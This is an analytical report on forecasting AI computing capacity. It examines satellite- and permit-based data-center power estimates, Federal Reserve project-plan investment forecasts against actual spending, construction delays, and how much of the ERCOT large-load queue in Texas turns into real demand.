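Adoption has therefore grown either faster than spending or much more slowly, depending on whether a forecaster counts ChatGPT users or the share of employees who use AI. ChatGPT started from a small base in 2023 and drew users from all over the world, which inflates its growth. The employee share understates growth because it cannot double again from 53 percent. Computing can keep doubling for years, so the employee share will fall behind it even if AI keeps spreading into more of each person's work.

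Growth in daily use matches growth in spending more closely. According to Gallup, the share of employees who use AI daily rose from 10 to 16 percent between August 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, a factor of 1.6. Spending growing at 70 percent a year would have risen by a factor of about 1.7 over that period. Two series that both grow quickly will often look alike over one year, so this match is not evidence that one causes the other.

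The comparison also leaves out how much of the new computing serves customers and how much goes to training and research. Anthropic has begun to report this split in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If the other large developers did the same, forecasters could compare customers' use with the computing that serves them.

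## How well construction records predict computing capacity

Forecasters need to know how much computing capacity will be added, as well as how companies divide their computers between customers and research. Outsiders estimate future capacity in two main ways. Epoch AI studies individual sites using satellite images and public records. Economists at the Federal Reserve add up companies' building plans and allow for some of them failing.

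### Reading a site from outside

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company announcements or social media, and then has to find it. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by matching its buildings to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

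The researchers then date the construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers about ten meters. These images are too coarse to show a cooling fan, but they show when a company clears land and when roofs go on. Once equipment arrives, the researchers need images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count the cooling units and their fans. Cooling indicates computing capacity because computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a site that can remove more heat can run more computers.

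Permits show what a company plans to add. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because the exhaust pollutes the air, owners normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's power. The estimate is less reliable for the largest AI sites, where owners increasingly install much less backup power than the site can use.

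Companies don't always build what their permits describe. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Announcements can be even less reliable. On April 21, 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "complete". The company had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later postponed the first phase to December 2026.

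### From cooling units to chips

To turn a count of cooling units into power, Epoch AI uses two formulas:

*IT power* = *capacity per cooling unit* × *number of units* ÷ *cooling overhead*

*Total facility power* = *IT power* × *peak PUE*

Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's footprint. The cooling overhead is a little more than 1 because it allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners.

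One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies nearly the same capacity. By industry convention, three gallons a minute carry away one cooling tower ton of heat, or 4,396 watts, so the flow corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts.

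A building's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, total facility power is 20% larger than IT power, so this building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

A third formula gives the number of chips:

*Number of chips* = *IT power* ÷ (*power per chip* × *server overhead* × *IT overhead*)

The two overheads cover the other parts of each server and the equipment that connects the servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. A chip that draws one kilowatt therefore needs 1.74 kilowatts in total, so if the Omaha building has 190 megawatts of IT power, it can hold about 109,000 such chips.

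Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI usually infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company has bought, and assumes that companies install them about three months after the sale. An estimate of a site's computing capacity therefore includes any error in the site's power estimate, plus a further error if the owner installed different chips from those assumed.

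### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI believes its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If it estimates 500 megawatts for a site, the true value is probably between about 360 and 700. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But it had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so the model's errors at new sites may be larger.

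Using several sources for one site narrows the range of power estimates. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, six estimates of total power fell between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists reports that an estimate for Colossus 1 based only on cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

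The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings are also difficult to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

The sites in Epoch AI's database hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, but the sites it misses could hold anywhere from about a quarter to more than twice as much as the ones it covers. Some of the missing sites are under 100 megawatts, because Epoch AI gives priority to large ones. Epoch AI also keeps adding sites, from 86 in September to 96 by late November, so a forecaster measuring construction should compare the same sites over time instead of using the database's total.

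### Growth in the largest sites

The 96 sites had a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts in late November. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold). Newer chips do more work per watt, so a forecast based only on megawatts would understate the growth in computing.

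The records for power and computing capacity also belong to different sites. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, first in power at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts but more computing capacity, equivalent to 1.11 million of Nvidia's H100 chips against 818,000 at New Carlisle. Colossus 2 therefore provides about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt.

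Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) also forecast that five named sites would probably pass one gigawatt of total facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. The latest estimates give a rough test of these forecasts, since facility power is usually 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power.

| Site | Forecast month | IT power, late November 2026 | Implied facility power | Past 1 gigawatt? |
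|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January | 1,037 MW | 1,240–1,560 MW | Yes |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | 946 MW | 1,140–1,420 MW | Yes |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March, borderline | 636 MW | 760–950 MW | No |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May | Under 473 MW | Under 710 MW | No |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July | 824 MW | 990–1,240 MW | Probably |

Epoch AI now lists the Fayetteville site as Fairwater Atlanta. Prometheus is not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which has 473 megawatts. So three of the five forecast sites probably reached a gigawatt by late November, and Prometheus was more than six months late. This test is generous, because Epoch AI produced both the forecasts and the later estimates. Two of the projects still fell behind, although all five were well under way when Epoch AI made its forecasts.

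### Spending on data center buildings

The Census Bureau's construction figures cover far more sites but exclude the servers inside them (Our World in Data, *How much is the US spending on building data centers?*, 2026). Spending on data center buildings was 93.9 percent higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. It had risen for 11 months in a row, and by at least 8 percent in each of the last five, according to Peck.

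Epoch AI puts the cost of everything but the computers in a gigawatt site at $12 billion, so data center construction spending at October's annual rate of $105.2 billion would pay for nearly nine gigawatts of IT power a year. AI capacity could be lower, because the Census Bureau's spending figures also cover data centers that run ordinary software, or higher, because they leave out land.

First estimates of data-center construction spending can be quite inaccurate. Barbosa, in *Market Snapshot*, gives the annual rate for April 2026 as $50.7 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reports that October's rate of $105.2 billion was $49.7 billion above the rate at the start of the year, which must have been about $55.5 billion. Since spending rose every month, April's true rate was higher than that, and the first estimate was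 at least 9 percent too low. By comparison, the U.S. Census Bureau revises its first estimate of total construction spending by an average of only 0.65 percent a month later.

The property company CBRE found that data center capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 gigawatts a year later, the first decline since 2020, according to The Real Deal (2026). A forecaster who took the decline as a sign that construction had peaked would have been misled, because spending nearly doubled afterward. Capacity under construction can fall simply because builders finish projects faster than they start new ones.

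### Forecasting from companies' plans

Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, try to look further ahead by starting from construction plans. They use records from 2003 to September 2025 from Dodge Construction Network, which follows building projects from planning to completion. The value of new data center plans in those records averaged about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, then reached almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

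The method needs three numbers from past projects. Companies abandoned 33 percent of their data center plans. The others took about 11 months on average to go from plan to construction. The time to build depends on the size of the project:

*months to build* = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(*cost in billions of dollars*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so build time rises slowly with cost. A $1 billion project takes about 19 months. For a $5 billion project, ln(5) is about 1.61, which gives about 23 months.

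Brandsaas and colleagues assume that a project spends its money evenly over that time, so the $5 billion project spends about $221 million a month. This is a compromise, since builders usually spend more on the structure early and owners install the equipment late. Because a third of plans fail, the project adds 67 percent of $221 million, or about $148 million a month, to the expected total. If the company announced the project in January 2026, its spending would on average begin in December 2026 and end in the fall of 2028.

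A real project would spend either $221 million a month or nothing, rather than $148 million. Brandsaas and colleagues therefore simulate the whole list of plans 1,000 times, randomly choosing which projects survive each time. A few projects are so large that the results form two clusters, a higher one in which the largest, such as Stargate, go ahead and a lower one in which companies abandon them.

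### The forecast and what happened

Brandsaas and colleagues used plans recorded by September 2025 to forecast that US investment in data centers, including equipment, would reach an annual rate of $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Ninety percent of their simulations fell between $240 billion and $450 billion.

The government does not publish this total, so Brandsaas and colleagues estimate it by adding spending on data center buildings to computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend. Epoch AI uses a similar method to estimate computing's share of GDP. The same calculation for 2026 starts with computer spending, which ran at an annual rate of $406.4 billion in the second quarter, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. Extending a straight line through the 2015–2022 figures gives about $185 billion for that quarter, so computer spending was $222 billion above trend.

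Spending on data center buildings is less certain. Egan (2026), in *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*, reports the first official estimate for the second quarter, $49.3 billion, as the total spent that quarter. The figure is almost certainly an annual rate, because it is very close to the annual rate the Census Bureau first reported for April. Later Census figures imply that the true annual rate was between about $55 billion and $74 billion.

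| Annual rate | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $180 billion | $370 billion |
| Computers above trend | $145 billion | $222 billion |
| Data center buildings | About $54 billion | $55–74 billion |
| Actual total | About $200 billion | $277–295 billion |

One quarter ahead, the forecast was about 10 percent too low. Three quarters ahead, actual spending was 20 to 25 percent below the forecast, though still within the range of the simulations. Data center investment had grown by about 40 percent or more in six months, rather than doubling as forecast.

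If abandonment alone explains the shortfall, companies must have dropped nearly half of their plans instead of a third. But a two-month delay to every project would have produced the same gap, because the forecast was rising so quickly.

Part of the gap may also come from mismatched definitions. Official statistics record a server when a company buys it, while the model spreads the cost over the whole construction period. If most chips arrive near the end of construction, the official total will stay below the model's estimate for as long as construction is speeding up. But the official total may include some ordinary office computers, which would raise it relative to the model's estimate.

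### A failure rate from before the boom

The 33 percent abandonment rate is the weakest part of the method. It comes from 1,711 projects with an average cost of $100 million, while the average plan in 2025 cost almost $2 billion. Only 169 of the projects cost more than $250 million, and companies abandoned 30 percent of those, so size alone did not make failure more likely. But a $10 billion campus may depend on lenders, power supplies and a single large customer in ways that a $300 million building does not.

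The sample probably also understates how often recent plans fail. Brandsaas and colleagues leave out plans that are still waiting to start and count a plan as abandoned once it has waited four years. Suppose companies announced 100 projects in 2024 and have since started 40, formally canceled 10 and left 50 waiting. The sample would include only the 50 that were started or canceled, so its abandonment rate would be 20 percent. If half of the waiting projects eventually failed, the true rate would be 35 percent.

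Even in the older data, the abandonment rate varied between about 20 and 45 percent from year to year. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that a rate of 45 percent would reduce their forecast by 18 percent, from $370 billion to about $304 billion. The actual figure was close to that, but a forecast that assumed a delay instead would be just as close.

The AI boom could raise or lower the rate at which companies abandon planned data centers. Amazon and Microsoft can pay for projects that smaller companies would have to drop, and customers are still short of computing capacity. But Brandsaas and colleagues note that companies might abandon more plans if they came to expect less from AI. High hopes for AI have also attracted developers who have never built a data center.

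### Delays and cancellations in 2026

The energy research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data center projects due to open in 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and estimated that 30 to 50 percent of them would be late (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported that projects totaling up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so few of those projects could have opened before 2027.

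SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data on construction, objected to headlines claiming that half of the year's data centers were late or canceled. It argued that most of these were speculative projects that no careful analyst would have expected in 2026, and that some had no financing, grid studies or equipment orders. On this view, Sightline's estimate shows how often announced projects fail, but is much less informative about projects already under construction.

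But projects under construction have been late too. The analytics firm SynMax used satellite images and found that about 40 percent of sites due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved deny that they are behind schedule. QTS is one of the few developers that publish the status of their projects. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of the nearly five gigawatts QTS had announced since January 2024 should have opened by the end of 2025 but was still under construction.

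Companies had not begun work on 526 of the 583 projects they announced in 2025, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, published after May 2026. In the Dodge records, two thirds of plans go ahead, and half of those start within six months. At that rate, about a third of the GlobalData projects should have started by the time the article appeared, but only a tenth had. The two databases may not be comparable, because companies often announce a campus long before they file plans for its first building. If they are comparable, the Federal Reserve model is much too optimistic about the newest plans.

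A single completion rate describes large projects such as Stargate poorly. OpenAI and its partners halted planned sites in the UK and Norway, and Oracle moved several OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028. In Abilene, the companies completed much of the original site but declined to expand it. A model that counts each plan as either built or abandoned can't represent that outcome.

### Local opposition

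Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that this roughly matched the total for all of 2025 and that the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 to 833. The $130 billion is about an eighth of the more than $1 trillion of data center plans that Dodge listed in September 2025. It includes projects that were only delayed, so the permanent loss must be smaller.

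Egan reports that by August more than 100 cities and counties had temporarily stopped construction of large data centers, and New York had become the first state to pause permits for new ones. About a dozen other states were considering similar measures.

Community opposition mainly affects projects that still need permission. It could raise the abandonment rate and lengthen the wait before construction without much effect on sites that already have roofs. It is therefore more likely to make the Federal Reserve model's predictions inaccurate than Epoch AI's forecasts, because the model's numbers come mostly from years when few communities organized against data centers. Projects can also fail while waiting for a grid connection, which depends more on utilities and regulators than on neighbors.

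### How far ahead the records reach

Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of total facility power typically costs $29 billion. The Federal Reserve formula gives a build time of about 26 months for a project of that size, well within Epoch AI's range of one to 3.6 years. The agreement is encouraging, but only 48 of the projects over $250 million in the Federal Reserve sample had finished, so the formula is based on few large projects.

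| Record | How far ahead it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installed cooling equipment | Shows present capacity | Chip type is a guess |
| Cleared land and roofs | 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt site | Opening dates slip |
| Permits | 2 to 3 years | Owners change their plans |
| Project plans | Almost 3 years for a $5 billion project | A third or more may never start |

Plans determine spending for only about a year, because spending after that depends increasingly on projects that companies have not yet announced. Brandsaas and colleagues forecast spending at an annual rate of $612 billion at the end of 2027 if companies keep announcing projects at their 2024–2025 pace. The forecast is $921 billion if that pace doubles and $357 billion if it falls to a quarter. Even in the last case, spending rises to $413 billion at the end of 2026 before it falls. A collapse in planning could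 therefore take a year or more to show up in spending figures.

New plans for buildings other than data centers have already weakened. Dodge's index of commercial and institutional plans, which usually leads construction spending by 12 to 18 months, fell 7.3 percent in February 2026, according to Electrical Marketing's *The Dodge Momentum Index Declines -7% in February* (2026). But data centers dominated the large projects that entered planning that month, so the index would be a poor guide to data center construction unless data centers were counted separately.

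Tracking the same plans from year to year would settle the doubt about abandonment. In the older data, nine in ten of the large projects that eventually started did so within 37 months. All of the 2024 plans will be that old by early 2028. If companies still abandon a third of their plans, about 60 percent of the 2024 plans should have started by then. Researchers should count the plans by dollar value, because one canceled campus can be worth more than dozens of small buildings that were built.

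Satellite images could show sooner whether projects are delayed or cancelled. If the largest sites planned in 2024 and 2025 have cleared land and walls going up but are a few months behind, the $370 billion forecast was mainly too early. If many of them are still undeveloped in late 2027, the forecast was too high.

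## How much of the power queue becomes real demand

A developer can clear land and put up walls without knowing when the site will get electricity. Companies usually request power earlier, but they ask for far more than they will use. Texas records help show how much more, because ERCOT divides its large-load queue into stages and state officials began checking in 2026 which requests were genuine.

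### From request to electricity

A developer who wants to connect a large load in Texas starts with the local utility that owns the power lines, and the utility reports the request to ERCOT. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra power and what it would have to build. If ERCOT approves the studies, the developer signs an agreement, pays toward the new equipment and posts financial security, which is money at risk if the project falls through. The utility then builds the connection while the developer builds the data center.

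Before the site can draw power, ERCOT must include it in a quarterly assessment of whether the grid will stay stable as new plants and customers join. A project that met the August 1, 2026 deadline for this assessment could expect power in the first quarter of 2027. The last step is permission to energize, and demand builds slowly after that. In August, ERCOT (2026) listed 17 large loads that needed only this permission, and expected them to take five years to reach their combined peak of 6.6 gigawatts.

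Power plants go through similar studies, but engineers mainly ask whether the lines can carry the plant's output away. For a large load, they must also ask whether the grid will have enough power to serve it. The large-load queue is also less public. ERCOT's monthly reports name individual power plants, so anyone can follow a solar farm from its request to its first day of operation. For large loads, ERCOT's rules require it to publish only total megawatts, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's presentations. Those totals don't show which projects moved forward and which dropped out.

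### Why developers ask for too much

Until 2026, a developer could join the Texas large-load queue by submitting little more than an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. ERCOT had designed its process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025. In June 2026, its vice president Jeff Billo told the board that ERCOT had minimal information about many of the requests, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

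Cheap requests encourage developers to file the same project in several places. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt campus and thinks any given utility has a 30 percent chance of supplying it on time. If it asks four utilities, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will rises to 76 percent. At $100,000 a request, the three extra requests cost $300,000, which is trivial for a campus that would cost about $19 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. The four requests add 2,000 megawatts to the queues, but only a quarter of that will become real demand even if the company builds exactly what it planned.

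Experts cited in Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) think a substantial part of the Texas queue may be speculative or duplicated, but nobody has published a count of the duplicates.

Rule changes can also swell a queue. ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) counted 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, while ERCOT was preparing to replace its one-by-one studies with a joint study of many projects. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) describes one batch of 137 submissions totaling about 140 gigawatts, an average of just over one gigawatt each. Demand for AI was growing too, but such a sudden jump suggests that developers were hurrying to apply before the rules changed.

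### The Texas queue in April 2026

In April the queue stood at 445.8 gigawatts, divided as follows.

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study and agreement requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The 1.3 percent in operation is not a conversion rate, because much of the total is new. ERCOT's figures imply a queue of about 232 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so almost half of the April total had arrived in the previous four months. No company could have connected a large data center in that time.

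A fairer calculation compares approved and operating load with an older queue. LLI Radar's earliest figure for the queue is 38.1 gigawatts, in September 2022. By April 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.1 gigawatts to energize, equal to 24 percent of the 2022 queue, and had observed 5.9 gigawatts in operation, or 15 percent.

These percentages are rough too. Some sites now operating probably joined the queue after September 2022, which makes the rates too high, and some projects from the 2022 queue may still open, which makes them too low. The 2022 queue probably contained a larger share of cryptocurrency mines, which are quicker to build than AI campuses. Still, 15 to 24 percent is more plausible than 1.3 percent, and the difference comes entirely from comparing like with like.

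Even the 5.9 gigawatts overstates what the sites draw on a typical day, because it adds up the highest demand each site has ever reached, according to ERCOT (2026). Adding up each site's highest demand during April alone gives 4.0 gigawatts, or 44 percent of the 9.0 gigawatts then approved. The same calculation for May gives 4.1 gigawatts (ERCOT, 2026). The sites may have peaked at different times within each month, but that makes little difference. In March, their separate peaks added up to 3.9 gigawatts, while their highest combined demand at any one moment was 3.8 gigawatts.

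The sum of the sites' all-time peaks is about 50% higher than the sum of their April peaks. Cryptocurrency miners may explain some of the gap, since they can switch off when power is expensive or mining pays badly, and some are rebuilding their sites for AI. So far, sites in Texas have drawn less than half of their approved power. Forecasting electricity use requires estimating both the share of requests that connect and the share of approved power that connected sites draw.

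### Why the totals disagree

News reports in 2026 gave totals for the same queue that differed by tens of gigawatts, mostly because the figures were from different dates.

| Date of count | Large-load queue |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW |
| Late 2024 | Just under 72 GW |
| October 2025 | Over 200 GW |
| End of 2025 | About 232 GW |
| March 26, 2026 | About 410 GW |
| April 2026 | 445.8 GW |
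| Late May 2026 | 438–439 GW |
| June 2026 | About 474 GW |
| July 28, 2026 | About 498 GW |

The figures for late 2024 and October 2025 come from Henry. The two best-known totals for the queue, 438 and 474 gigawatts, both circulated in the summer of 2026. ERCOT gave its board the 438 figure in early June, from a count made in late May. The governor's August letter used the 474 figure, but *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators, dates it to June.

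The small drop between April and May may reflect cancellations, like those ERCOT reported in February and early March, or a difference in how far ahead each count extended. The July figure is the sum of the five groups into which ERCOT sorted projects for its new joint study, so it may not cover exactly the same projects as the June total.

Reports also differ on data centers' share of the queue. ABC13 gives about 70 percent of projects, while Vegas gives about 90 percent of gigawatts. Both can be true because data centers request more power than most other customers.

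### Batch Zero

ERCOT's joint study, called Batch Zero, evaluates all qualifying projects together instead of one at a time. Texas's utility regulator approved the rules on June 18, 2026, and they took effect on July 11. Under the old method, engineers studied each data center without knowing how many nearby projects would also be built, and each new request could make their results obsolete.

The rules sort projects into three groups, according to ERCOT (2026). A "base load" is a project far enough along that the study treats its power as already promised, not a source of constant demand as the term usually means. A "studied load" will get an allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032 based on what the grid can support, which may be less than it requested. ERCOT excludes the rest, which must wait for a later round. ERCOT hopes to start that round around June 2027, according to Data Center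 Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | Gigawatts | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 430 MW |
| Eligible, group undecided | 49 | 25 | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 MW |
| Excluded, no technical model by the deadline | 47 | 20 | 430 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 MW |

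About 205 gigawatts were therefore eligible, or 41 percent of the total. In April only about 125 gigawatts had reached ERCOT with studies, so developers seem to have completed many studies in the weeks before the July 10 deadline. The most advanced projects were on average half the size of those without a study. Smaller sites may be easier to connect, or developers without firm plans may request more power because asking for a gigawatt costs little more than asking for half of one.

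The base-load group also includes sites that already run. The data center company Core Scientific received conditional base-load status for an existing 300 megawatts at its Pecos site, and another 300 megawatts there became studied load. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* reports that the company will not know its final allocation at Pecos until Batch Zero ends.

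The energy data company Enverus expected far fewer projects to qualify. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reported in June that Enverus estimated Batch Zero would include 55 projects with 21.7 gigawatts, and that 37 gigawatts would probably wait for later rounds. Enverus examined 197 projects, while ERCOT sorted 688, so the two did not start from the same list. The Enverus figure also looks low because AEP Texas alone said it had signed customers for 41 gigawatts by 2030. But ERCOT's 205 gigawatts includes every project that filed the right documents on time, whether or not it can prove what it claimed.

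### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data center in the connection process before any more could move forward. In his letter, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), he wrote that projects that broke the rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid." ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines permission to energize.

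The Batch Zero rules let developers support many of their claims with a signed declaration. In its audit, ERCOT plans to ask for documents behind those declarations that would be hard to fake, such as purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, contracts with builders, and a deed or lease for the land. If the developer won't use the computers itself, ERCOT can ask for a binding contract with the company that will. It also plans to inspect some of the sites where developers want power before April 2027. Any project that fails the audit or doesn't respond will lose its place in Batch Zero.

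A contract with an end customer is especially useful evidence about AI because it shows that the developer has already found a tenant, rather than only hoping that a cloud company will rent the site.

ERCOT sent utilities its conditional classifications on September 3, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). It also published a separate survey of data centers' effects on nearby communities (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). ERCOT is due to report on the audit and the survey on December 10, 2026, a week before the regulator meets. Early results suggest that many developers were not ready. By August ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models that show how a site would affect the grid, and only about 18 percent were acceptable the first time, though a faulty model doesn't mean that a project is fake. Developers had 24 days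 to correct the others.

The pause also affects the most reliable stage of the queue. The peak power requested for the 17 loads waiting only for permission to energize exceeds the most that all large loads in Texas have ever drawn. Some were due to open in 2026, but Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that no large data center will come online in the state before the audit ends. Energized load in late 2026 will therefore look flat for a political reason. It would be a mistake to read this as weak demand for AI, as it would have been to read the surge in requests early in the year as pure demand.

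Batch Zero will also miss its April 9, 2027 deadline, according to an ERCOT official, who could not yet give the regulator a new date. Developers who expected an allocation that spring now have to plan without one.

### A historical realization rate

ERCOT must turn the queue into a demand forecast to decide which power lines Texas needs. Its preliminary forecast in April put peak demand at 367.8 gigawatts in 2032, including more than 250 gigawatts from large loads. The grid's record at the time was 85.5 gigawatts. ERCOT warned that actual growth would probably be lower. The forecast in effect assumed that large loads equal to around 60 percent of the queue at the time would be drawing power within six years.

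Data Center Frontier reports that early in 2026 ERCOT considered correcting for this with a realization rate, the share of utilities' expected computing load that had actually connected. If utilities had expected 4 gigawatts by a certain date and only 2 had connected, the rate would be 50 percent, and ERCOT could halve the next set of expectations.

ERCOT recommended using the loads that qualify for Batch Zero instead. This avoids relying on a historical rate, which would come mostly from smaller and older projects, many of them cryptocurrency mines, and would treat a project with a tenant the same as one without. But counting every qualified project in full assumes that all of them will be built and will use all the power they were promised, and Texas sites have so far drawn less than half of theirs. ERCOT could improve on both methods by counting only the projects that qualify and then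 discounting their megawatts based on what similar sites have used.

ERCOT has postponed its final long-term forecast until it finishes classifying the loads. If the final forecast is much lower than April's, the drop will mostly reflect better checking rather than companies cutting back.

Meanwhile, actual demand has grown much more slowly. In July 2026 the Texas grid set a demand record of 91.1 gigawatts, 5.6 gigawatts above the previous record from August 2023 (ERCOT, 2026). That increase reflects hot weather, new residents and every other kind of customer.

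### What power plants suggest

According to Berkeley Lab, 13 percent of the power plants that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 are running, 75 percent were withdrawn, and 12 percent are still waiting. Even if all the waiting projects eventually opened, the conversion rate for that period would be 25 percent.

The wait from request to operation has also grown, from less than two years for the typical plant completed in 2008 to nearly five years for one completed in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition. A conversion rate measured three or four years after a request would therefore miss many plants that later opened, and the same may be true of large loads.

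If large loads in Texas converted at 13 to 25 percent, the April queue would yield between 58 and 111 gigawatts of connected capacity. But data centers might convert at a higher or lower rate than power plants. Their owners are often richer, and a company that needs computers may pay for grid upgrades that a wind farm could not afford. But data centers can be built almost anywhere, unlike wind farms, which need windy sites, so their developers have more reason to file several requests and keep only one. The power plant range is similar to the 15 to 24 percent from the 2022 queue, but neither estimate is precise enough to confirm the other.

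International forecasts are a useful check on the total. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). They used about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). The increase of about 515 terawatt-hours equals a constant draw of about 59 gigawatts.

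Data centers account for about 427 of the 474 gigawatts in the Texas queue. Even half of what they requested would be 213 gigawatts, more than three times the growth the agency expects worldwide. The Texas requests run past 2030 and the agency's forecast may be too low, but it would have to be far too low for most of the queue to be real. The agency lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland among the places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can support. It expects grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to hold back growth.

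### What happens when requests cost money

If cheap requests are inflating the queue, a higher price should shrink it, and the size of the drop should indicate how much of the queue was speculative. Ohio is the clearest example. AEP Ohio, a sister utility of AEP Texas, stopped signing up new data centers in the Columbus area in 2023 because its lines were running out of capacity. In July 2025, state regulators approved a new contract for large data centers. A customer must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years including a gradual start. A company that signs up for 500 megawatts and uses 200 pays for 425.

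AEP Ohio's list of interested data centers then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Developers of more than half the listed capacity would not promise to pay for the power. Some of their projects may have been genuine, since a developer with a good site but no tenant can't safely sign a 12-year contract, and some companies may have moved to states with easier terms. The drop shows that a queue can lose over half its size in months without any change in the demand for AI, but it doesn't show that the remaining 13 gigawatts will all be built.

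Texas chose a one-time payment. Projects in Batch Zero need financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for the 500-megawatt campus. Filing in four places would tie up $100 million, which should discourage small developers with little money. But that is only about 0.5 percent of the cost of building the site and filling it with computers, so a large technology company could afford to hold several places in line. A minimum-payment contract is a stronger filter because the cost of an unused place grows every year.

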